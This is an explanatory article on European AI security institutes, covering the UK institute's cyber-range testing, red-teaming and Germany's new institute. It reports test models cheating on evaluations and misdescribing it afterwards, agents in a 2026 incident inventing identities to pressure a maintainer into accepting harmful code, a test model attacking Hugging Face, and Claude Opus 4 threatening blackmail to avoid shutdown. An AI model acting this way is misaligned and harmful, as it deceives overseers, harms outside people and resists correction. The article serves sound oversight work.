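# AI security institutes in Europe: what they are, how states are setting them up, and the dispute over their role

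## What an AI security institute is

An AI security institute (AISI) is a state body whose technical staff test the most capable AI models and tell their government what those models can do. Britain founded the first one in November 2023. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists comparable bodies in nine other countries, including France, Japan and the United States, and one at European Union level. The German government formally announced its own institute, AISI Deutschland, on 31 August 2026.

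Governments set up these bodies to learn about AI models independently of the companies that make them. A company usually tests a new model before releasing it and largely decides for itself which results to publish. A ministry that must judge whether banks or hospitals now face a new sort of attack cannot check the company's account without its own engineers and access to the model.

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model found security holes in a range of programs, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes further gains on short hacking exercises and a marked improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The German government, by contrast, at first had no access to the model, according to the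 dpa-AFX news report *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. In late October the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in touch with Anthropic but had still run no tests of its own, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a news report on the government's answers to parliamentary questions. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had complained in June that the federal government lacked a sufficiently detailed situational assessment, or *Lagebild*, of what frontier models can do and what effects they have.

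The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly describes the new body's task as making sure that sudden progress in AI does not catch Britain or the rest of the world off guard.

### Three marks

An AI security institute is a state-backed body that does technical work on advanced AI models but has no power to permit or forbid them. These three traits distinguish it from other bodies that deal with AI. The definition draws on *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found the same traits in all of them.

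A state-backed institute receives public money, gets its task from the state, and reports to the state. All three of the early institutes sat inside or beneath a ministry. The American one belonged to NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department, and the Japanese one to an agency under the economics ministry. The British one began in the science ministry and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute* page. Araujo and colleagues expect two advantages from this arrangement. An institute may see sensitive information that other agencies would not give to a private group. It also negotiates with companies from a stronger position, because a company that turns down a government's request may face stricter rules later. They offer this as a likely effect but did not measure it.

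The technical work centres on testing. Araujo and colleagues found three functions around it: research, work on standards, and cooperation with other governments and with industry. Institutes differ in how much of this they do themselves. The British and American institutes hired well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, and the British one developed and published tests. Japan's institute said it would do no research and development and planned to use its partners' tests. "Technical" therefore has to include a body that can run a test and judge the result but did not invent the test, though it does not include a general office for AI policy. None of the three institutes took charge of all AI issues, and questions about AI in medicine or at work stayed with the agencies for those fields.

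An institute without regulatory power may be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous. Wählisch points out that it cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or hand over the model for more tests. The trade association techUK (2024) described the British institute in the same way soon after its founding, saying that the developer decides on release and that the institute's results serve as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Araujo and colleagues see benefits in the arrangement, because a body that issues no licences or fines needs less procedure, can move faster, and stays out of some of the political fights over a large industry. Whether those benefits outweigh the weakness is one of the main disputes about these institutes. An institute's findings can still have consequences, since a minister or regulator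 who reads them may have the powers that the institute lacks.

### Frontier models, evaluations and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey, while a narrow one might only read X-rays. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the British AI summit of November 2023, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary in 2026, so an institute has to update its tests as models improve.

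An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The three are easy to confuse. If a model refuses a tester's request to write an attack program, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards, but the model may still be able to write the program, and a user who gets around the safeguards may get it. To learn what the model is capable of, the tester has to draw out its best performance, for instance by rewording the request, supplying tools or allowing more attempts, which specialists call elicitation. To learn what ordinary users will encounter, the tester leaves the model in its normal state, and the same task may produce a quite different result.

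Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. Warnings are most useful at this stage because the developer can still change the model, and the people who run hospitals or power grids can still prepare. An institute with no regulatory power gets this access only if the company agrees. After release, it can test the model much as any other customer can, but attackers can use the model too.

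### Safety and security

The German word *Sicherheit* covers both security and safety, but Germany's institute, AISI Deutschland, divides them between two agencies. Security means protecting an AI system and its data from deliberate attack and misuse, while safety concerns unintended failure. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the examples of an autonomous car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that overlooks a tumour on an X-ray as safety failures. The BSI handles security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which otherwise regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications, handles safety.

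British usage was different from the start. The Bletchley Declaration treated both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as safety matters, and the early British "safety" tests checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The same test of hacking ability was thus safety work in London in 2023 and would be security work in Berlin in 2026, so a body's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Some names have also changed. Britain's institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the FedScoop article *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety".

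Some events concern both safety and security. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to admit in 2026 that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real companies. For the developers this was an unintended failure, and so a safety matter, but the affected companies had suffered a cyberattack. In Germany the BSI, which handles the security side, examined one such incident, in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Specialists use the term loss of control for the wider risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. If one agency is responsible for attacks and another for errors, it is not obvious which should handle this risk.

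### The Seoul Statement of Intent

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK Government, comes closest to an agreed international description of these bodies. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union endorsed it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement praises efforts to create or expand bodies with public or state support, including AI safety institutes, that "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" for "commercially and publicly available" AI systems.

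This description is broad. Because of the "and/or", it covers a body that only writes guidance and never tests a model. It doesn't mention regulatory power, so both regulators and research institutes can fit it. It also doesn't mention access to models before release, which later became the most sought-after thing an institute can have.

The statement also commits countries to very little. The leaders only praised institutions of this kind and announced that they would coordinate their efforts. Nothing in the text obliges a country to found one, and Germany took more than two years to decide that it would. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the founding of the German institute as fulfilling a commitment under the statement, and German politicians and lobbyists have cited Seoul in much the same way.

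### The international network

The leaders in Seoul also declared a shared ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They left its goals and methods open, as the American think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Technical experts from the member governments first met in San Francisco in November 2024, shortly after the paper came out. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

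The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was still the same in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent but are not members, while Kenya is a member but did not endorse it. India, which has an institute by Wählisch's count, is not a member either. Pralle and colleagues report that Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the German institute is meant to join.

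Much of the network's published work concerns method. After San Diego the members set out eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also read through the records of test runs, because a score can hide a fault in the test, and test in several languages, since safeguards that hold in one may fail in another. Such rules matter in a young field, even if some sound elementary, because two institutes that give the same model different tools and different numbers of attempts will get different scores, and their governments could draw opposite conclusions.

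The members could not agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explicit account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also had no settled method for testing a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. They left open how much to publish, since a full description of a dangerous test can help someone who wants to cause harm. Canada's institute later proposed publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive data and working tricks for getting past safeguards. The French institute, INESIA, addressed the shortage of staff and computing power. It advises asking first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and beginning with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

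In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which gives the institutes and other outside evaluators recommendations on the choice of tests, comparability, elicitation and record-keeping. Shared methods make it easier for one government to rely on another's results, but they do not give a country access to a model or to a partner's confidential findings about that model.

### The EU's AI Act in outline

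Institutes inside the European Union work alongside the AI Act, a law that Britain does not have. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. National market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems on the market, such as software that sorts job applications, comply with the law, and they can act when the systems do not. In Germany the central authority for this is the BNetzA. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, which have many uses and underlie chatbots. The makers of the most capable models, legally classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra duties. Pralle and colleagues explain that the Act ties systemic risk to effects on the Union's market as a whole and to harm that can spread widely, not to the exposure of any single country. National security remains the responsibility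 of each member state. The Act requires member states to designate supervisory authorities, but not to found an AI security institute.

### Hard cases

The EU AI Office belongs to the network but does not fully meet the definition. It has public backing, though from the Union and not from a single state. It also does technical work on advanced models. Araujo and colleagues point to its safety unit and list the evaluation of general-purpose models among its core activities. But it enforces law, so it lacks the third mark. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations concluded in 2024 that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The think tank argued that companies may find it harder to trust a body that can also act against them, and that the office had taken on an institute's work as an afterthought to its legal task. It added that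 the office still had no head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch, whereas the British institute had recruited prominent researchers in less time. The staffing criticism concerned a start-up phase and is now dated, but the legal objection still applies because the AI Act makes the office an enforcer. The office is best understood as a regulator that does some of an institute's work and represents the Union among the institutes.

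Spain's AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is further from the definition. It has state backing and may well employ technical staff, but its role under the AI Act is to supervise AI systems in use across the economy, with no special focus on the most advanced models. It also has supervisory powers, which an institute does not have. A country with such an agency may still lack its own knowledge of what the newest models can do.

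A university laboratory is not an AI security institute either. Like an institute, it may study frontier models with great skill, and it has no regulatory power. But no government has given it the task of informing it, it has no routine access to secret information, and a company can refuse its requests with few consequences. Public funding does not make such a laboratory an institute. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), a large state-funded research organisation, runs a body with almost the same name as AISI Deutschland. According to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, its staff in Sankt Augustin and Ulm work on standard-compliant AI, cybersecurity in shared data systems and autonomous transport. This is state-funded technical research by a body without regulatory power, but it concerns dependable engineering, and the body's stated tasks do not include testing the newest general-purpose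 models for a government.

The remaining case is the cybersecurity agency with an AI team, such as the BSI. It is a state body, and many of its teams deal with AI. The BSI lists traffic-sign recognition and deep neural networks among their subjects, along with a yearly workshop on how to audit AI systems. This work is technical, but most of it is not on frontier models. The BSI also has enforcement powers in information security, so it has the first mark, part of the second and not the third. Yet the BSI and the BNetzA, which has its own powers under the AI Act, together make up the first phase of AISI Deutschland. The BSI has stated that the new institute will neither regulate nor carry out market surveillance. AISI Deutschland therefore has all three marks on paper, but its first staff come from two authorities that each lack the third, and a developer who hands over an unreleased model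 has to trust that the two roles will stay separate.

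## The British institute and how it tests a model

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI in its own publications) is one of the largest bodies of its kind. Other governments have started to treat its work as a blueprint, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express.

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that Ian Hogarth chaired in 2023, and kept the taskforce's focus on the most serious dangers of advanced models. Around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the government also tripled its investment in public AI computing to £300 million. The money was for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and ministers promised the taskforce priority access to both, according to Business News Wales' *Investment Boost Making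 British AI Supercomputing 30 Times More Powerful*.

The institute is a unit within a government department, first the science ministry (DSIT) and now the Cabinet Office, so it can share its findings with ministers and security agencies without sending them outside government. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, DSIT also gave it a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

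### Size and resources

The institute has more than 250 staff, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The New York Times counted about 100 in May 2026, so either the institute has grown very fast or the two figures cover different groups, perhaps all staff in one case and only researchers in the other.

The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, and the government granted it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its present budget. The money is part of an AI security package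 that techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts at more than £415 million. The largest item in the package is a new biosecurity initiative. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury justified the package by the need to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from AI-enabled threats. The technology industry body techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its budget submission.

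Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because each attempt at a hard task can run for many hours and the institute needs many attempts. A UK government policy paper guarantees the institute dedicated access to public machines. On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents, and CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* presented the pledge alongside the institute's work. But the recipients Nvidia names are the wider British research community, two university-led laboratories called BOLD and SOFAIR, and Imperial College London. The institute may benefit from their findings, but the pledged computing time is not part of its own resources.

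### Getting the model

The institute needs a developer's permission to evaluate a model. It receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The agreements do not cover every model. As of September, Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the earlier Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and its evaluation of that model is its best known.

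The developer also decides which version of the model to give the institute. Public versions of frontier models come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. As a trusted partner, the institute can have these filters switched off for its cyber tests, so that it tests the model's underlying ability rather than the product ordinary customers can buy.

Timing limits what a developer can do with the results. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model in mid-November. A few days may be enough to adjust a filter or warn the authorities, but hardly enough to retrain a model.

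### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

UK AISI concentrates on dangers that could affect national security. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered hacking, biology and chemistry, model autonomy, and political persuasion. Each threat needs its own kind of test. In biology, the institute studies a person working with a model, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Non-experts with AI help were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. For autonomy, it tests the model alone. In two years, models' success rates on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60%, although the institute thought such copying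 was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

To test hacking ability, the institute first adapted public puzzles and then built its own simulated networks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it made the change because the puzzles were too simple, too unlike real networks, and had little of the monitoring that real defenders use. The institute's designers based the networks on risk modelling, in which analysts start with a harm, such as the takeover of a company's network, and work out what an attacker would have to accomplish to cause it.

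The evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 used both kinds of test. In the puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The AI Security Institute grades these challenges at four levels of difficulty: technically minded non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An expert-level task can require up to ten years of experience, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

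Even an expert puzzle tests one skill at a time, but an intruder in a real network has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain of attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from the first look around to complete control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

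Because the designers planted the weaknesses, they know that a solution exists and can measure how far along the chain a model gets, but real networks have no such planted chain. These ranges also had no human defenders and almost no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Drawing out what the model can do

A model that only answers questions in a chat window cannot attack anything, so for a cyber test the evaluators connect it to software that lets it issue commands, see the results and choose its next step. They also tell it plainly what to achieve. A model set up this way is called an agent.

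The evaluators also limit how long the agent may keep trying, measured in tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. In the Mythos Preview evaluation, the limit was 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at the two easier levels of puzzle, 50 million for the two harder levels, and 100 million for the ranges. Mythos Preview got further through the ranges with every increase in the token budget up to the limit, and the institute expected a larger budget to take it further still. Its score on "The Last Ones" is therefore best read as a minimum.

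### Scoring the results

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones" from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. If the institute had counted only full completions, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first machine.

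The institute measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, so that ministers can make sense of a model's success rate. For example, Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved in about ten minutes a puzzle that could take a security expert about 12 hours. The institute uses many such timings to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert hours, that the model can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

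The measure is now running out of hard tasks. Both models solved almost all of the longest ones, even under the tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. Once a model solves every task, the evaluators cannot tell how much more it could do.

Small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight. In its report on GPT-5.5, the institute gave that model 71.4% on the hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but it had given Mythos Preview 73% a few weeks earlier. The two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the two models' scores in the GPT-5.5 report. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described GPT-5.5 as "the second model to complete the range", which is a more reliable finding than any ranking by percentage points.

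A model can also pass a test by cheating. The institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, meaning shortcuts and actions that broke the rules of the task, and found it in all five. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs and Mythos Preview, which had the lowest rate of the five, in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and some attacked systems that were not part of the test. Questioning the models afterwards did not reliably expose the cheating, since they described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. The automated monitor that searched the run records may also have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

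### What a failed test proves

In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower". One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a series of failures may be partly bad luck, so this result does not show that industrial systems were safe from the model.

A short calculation shows how much room luck leaves. Suppose that a model has a true success rate *p* on some task and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

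*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). With a hundred failures in a hundred attempts, this upper bound drops to about 3%. Evaluators would need 299 attempts without a success to push it below 1%. For long series, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

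Whether 3% is reassuring depends on how many times an attacker can try. Someone with a single attempt will probably fail, but someone who tries once at each of ten companies has about a 26% chance of getting into at least one, and automated attempts take little effort. A government that reads "the model failed every test" should therefore ask how many tests there were.

The formula also accounts only for chance. It does not help if the evaluators gave the model poor tools, too few tokens or a faulty task, because even a thousand failures under those conditions are little evidence of how the model would perform under the right ones. In "Cooling Tower", for example, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment, as the institute itself noted. In later results that Help Net Security reported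 in mid-May, Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. It had solved "The Last Ones" half as often in April, but chance could explain the change, since two sets of ten attempts with the same underlying success rate would differ by three or more roughly a quarter of the time.

### Telling the developer, the government and the public

The institute's red team tries to get past a model's safeguards, as an attacker would. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares the weaknesses it finds with the company concerned. The team's leader, Xander Davies, told the New York Times that companies try to fix them and report back.

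Safeguards appear to be improving. The time the red team needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40-fold according to DSIT. But the team still found one in every system it tested. The institute attributes the differences between models mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences, so it is hard to tell how much the institute itself contributed to the improvement.

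The institute works with the national security agencies, above all the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on how to protect themselves. The Mythos Preview report pointed companies to the NCSC's basic scheme for protecting against common attacks and recommended regular updates, strict access control and thorough record-keeping. It gave this ordinary advice because the institute had shown that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

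The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It also publishes broader surveys of its results, beginning with the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. DSIT stressed that this report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

### The incident of July 2026

The institute tests models at full strength, with filters off and internet access, and this led to a security incident in the summer of 2026. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project, whose code is public and open to outside contributions. They declared an incident and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

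According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the harmful code. The volunteer refused. Agents also tried to persuade strangers to run harmful files, and one left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier was in place to stop it if they had not been.

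By these counts, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are not a reliable guide to other settings, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent, since later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models never overstepped in their combined 44 runs. Even if those runs had been independent and the models alike, the true rate could still be almost 7% by the formula for failed tests.

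The agents stayed inside the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems, but the institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools. Nobody had told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the institute's 35-page technical report, counts five possible contributing factors. The faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, as Scientific American also noted. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and not with characters in an exercise.

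The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until the 28th. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow an evaluation while it ran, and general security monitoring picked up the traffic only afterwards. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its own measurements showed hacking ability doubling every few months, so it was well placed to foresee the problem.

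The institute has since required evaluators to justify internet access for each test, which used to be the default. It is building finer controls on what agents can reach in its cyber ranges and introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the limits of the test. It is also adding checks that every task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and searching the records of past evaluations for similar behaviour. That search seems well advised, because in the institute's work on cheating, too, a model given a task that was unsolvable by mistake tried to reach the institute's test systems through an outside service.

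The published account of the incident comes from the institute, which caused it. The institute presents the behaviour as the sort of thing it exists to uncover in controlled evaluations. That description is generous, because the activity went on for three days with nobody watching. However, the institute published the numbers and its own mistakes, informed the affected parties, and said it intended to have METR, an independent American evaluator, review the incident. The scope of that review was still under discussion when the report came out.

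### A harder test: Zero Energy

The institute's newest published evaluation appeared on 1 December 2026 and shows how its practice has changed and how quickly its tests become too easy for new models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all runs took place without internet access. The institute also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

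Zero Energy is a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the agent's goal is to obtain an administrator's credential for the research section. The institute spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range has much stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and the designers planted no route to the goal. The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI. The agents received the goal but no hints.

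AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reached it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

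The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, a small sum for a state institute or a criminal group. Both models formed hypotheses about the unfamiliar defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

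The institute had not expected any model released in 2026 to succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as telling The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range took five months to build and was beaten at the first attempt, so a harder one is now necessary. Countries that are only now founding institutes will face the same problem with fewer people.

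The result needs several qualifications. The models ran without the developer's safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates. One standard Windows protection was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error that the institute's review missed also let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The test therefore measured what the models could do once inside a network, and gave little information on whether they could break in.

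AISI calls its findings a floor because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the results. That is reasonable as a description of the models' skill. But the configuration error made the range easier than its designers intended, so the evaluation cannot show how the models would have performed on Zero Energy as planned. The next version will test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

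The NCSC issued advice based on the evaluation the day it appeared. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks without human help, though the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. His post also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to close security holes within hours instead of days. He expected comparable abilities to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, during 2027.

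## How Germany founded its institute

Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent on 21 May 2024 but did not decide to found an institute until 8 June 2026. The delay was partly due to a change of government. The coalition that had endorsed the statement collapsed in November 2024, and a new government took office only in May 2025. The new government then waited another year. The most likely reason is that it thought the BSI in Germany and the EU AI Office in Brussels already did the work.

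### What Germany already had

The BSI has had an office on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken since 2021. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a talk on the BSI's international work, Kühn (2025) put the office's staff at about 30 and listed two AI units. One works on the security of AI itself, and the other develops methods for assessing AI systems and gives technical support to digital consumer protection. According to the BSI, the agency runs its yearly workshop on auditing AI with the association of Germany's technical inspection companies (TÜV) and a Fraunhofer research institute. The agency also took part in an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, dpa-AFX reported.

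Germany had engineers who could examine an AI system, and it had some contacts abroad. But most of this work concerned whether a given product was secure enough to use. The few dozen people doing it had other duties and could not easily also assess what the newest American model could do to German hospitals or power grids.

In July 2025, Germany's federal government gave a written answer to questions from the AfD, the largest opposition party (Bundesregierung, 2025). The AfD had asked about press reports of a test in which Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The government replied that it had no further information about the test. It relied on various sources for its general understanding of such models, including the International AI Safety Report, a public survey of the research.

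The AfD also asked whether the government would set up a central body to test AI systems that can modify themselves. The government answered only that a law then in draft would settle which authorities monitor the market for AI systems. It planned no national rules for AI models beyond the AI Act and pointed instead to the EU AI Office, which is responsible for supervising general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks from them and reporting these risks to the member states. If the office did this well, a German body might only duplicate its work.

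The government also interpreted the Seoul statement broadly, taking the planned cooperation to include research programmes and other institutions, such as supervisory authorities, as well as safety institutes. The wording is loose enough to permit this interpretation, under which Germany could keep its promise without founding an institute. The government was already funding interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethical AI, and it spent another €50 million a year on five university AI centres that do some similar research. However, funding for the projects fell by about a sixth, from about €9.4 million in 2023 to €7.9 million in 2024, the year Germany endorsed the statement, and none of them was set up to assess for ministers what a new model can do.

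### The campaign for an institute

Four months before that answer, Fox and Leicht (2025), of the KIRA centre, a German think tank on AI risks, argued in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that Germany could not rely on others in this way. They complained that nothing had happened since Seoul and that Germany was still outside the international network, while the British institute already had more than 100 employees.

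They objected to relying on Brussels because the AI Office, as an EU authority, has no mandate for national security. Like the Centre for Future Generations, they also doubted that companies would confide in a regulator. They objected to relying on allies because Britain or the United States might not share their findings in time, especially if these mainly concerned their own national interests. They also cited a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed an American-led coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that did not include Germany.

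Fox and Leicht argue that even generous allies would not fully solve the problem, because Germany would still need someone in government who can judge a foreign institute's information and decide what to do about it. For example, a warning that a model can break into a certain kind of network is of little use to a ministry if nobody there can tell whether German networks are of that kind. This is the stronger half of their argument because it does not depend on guessing how allies will behave.

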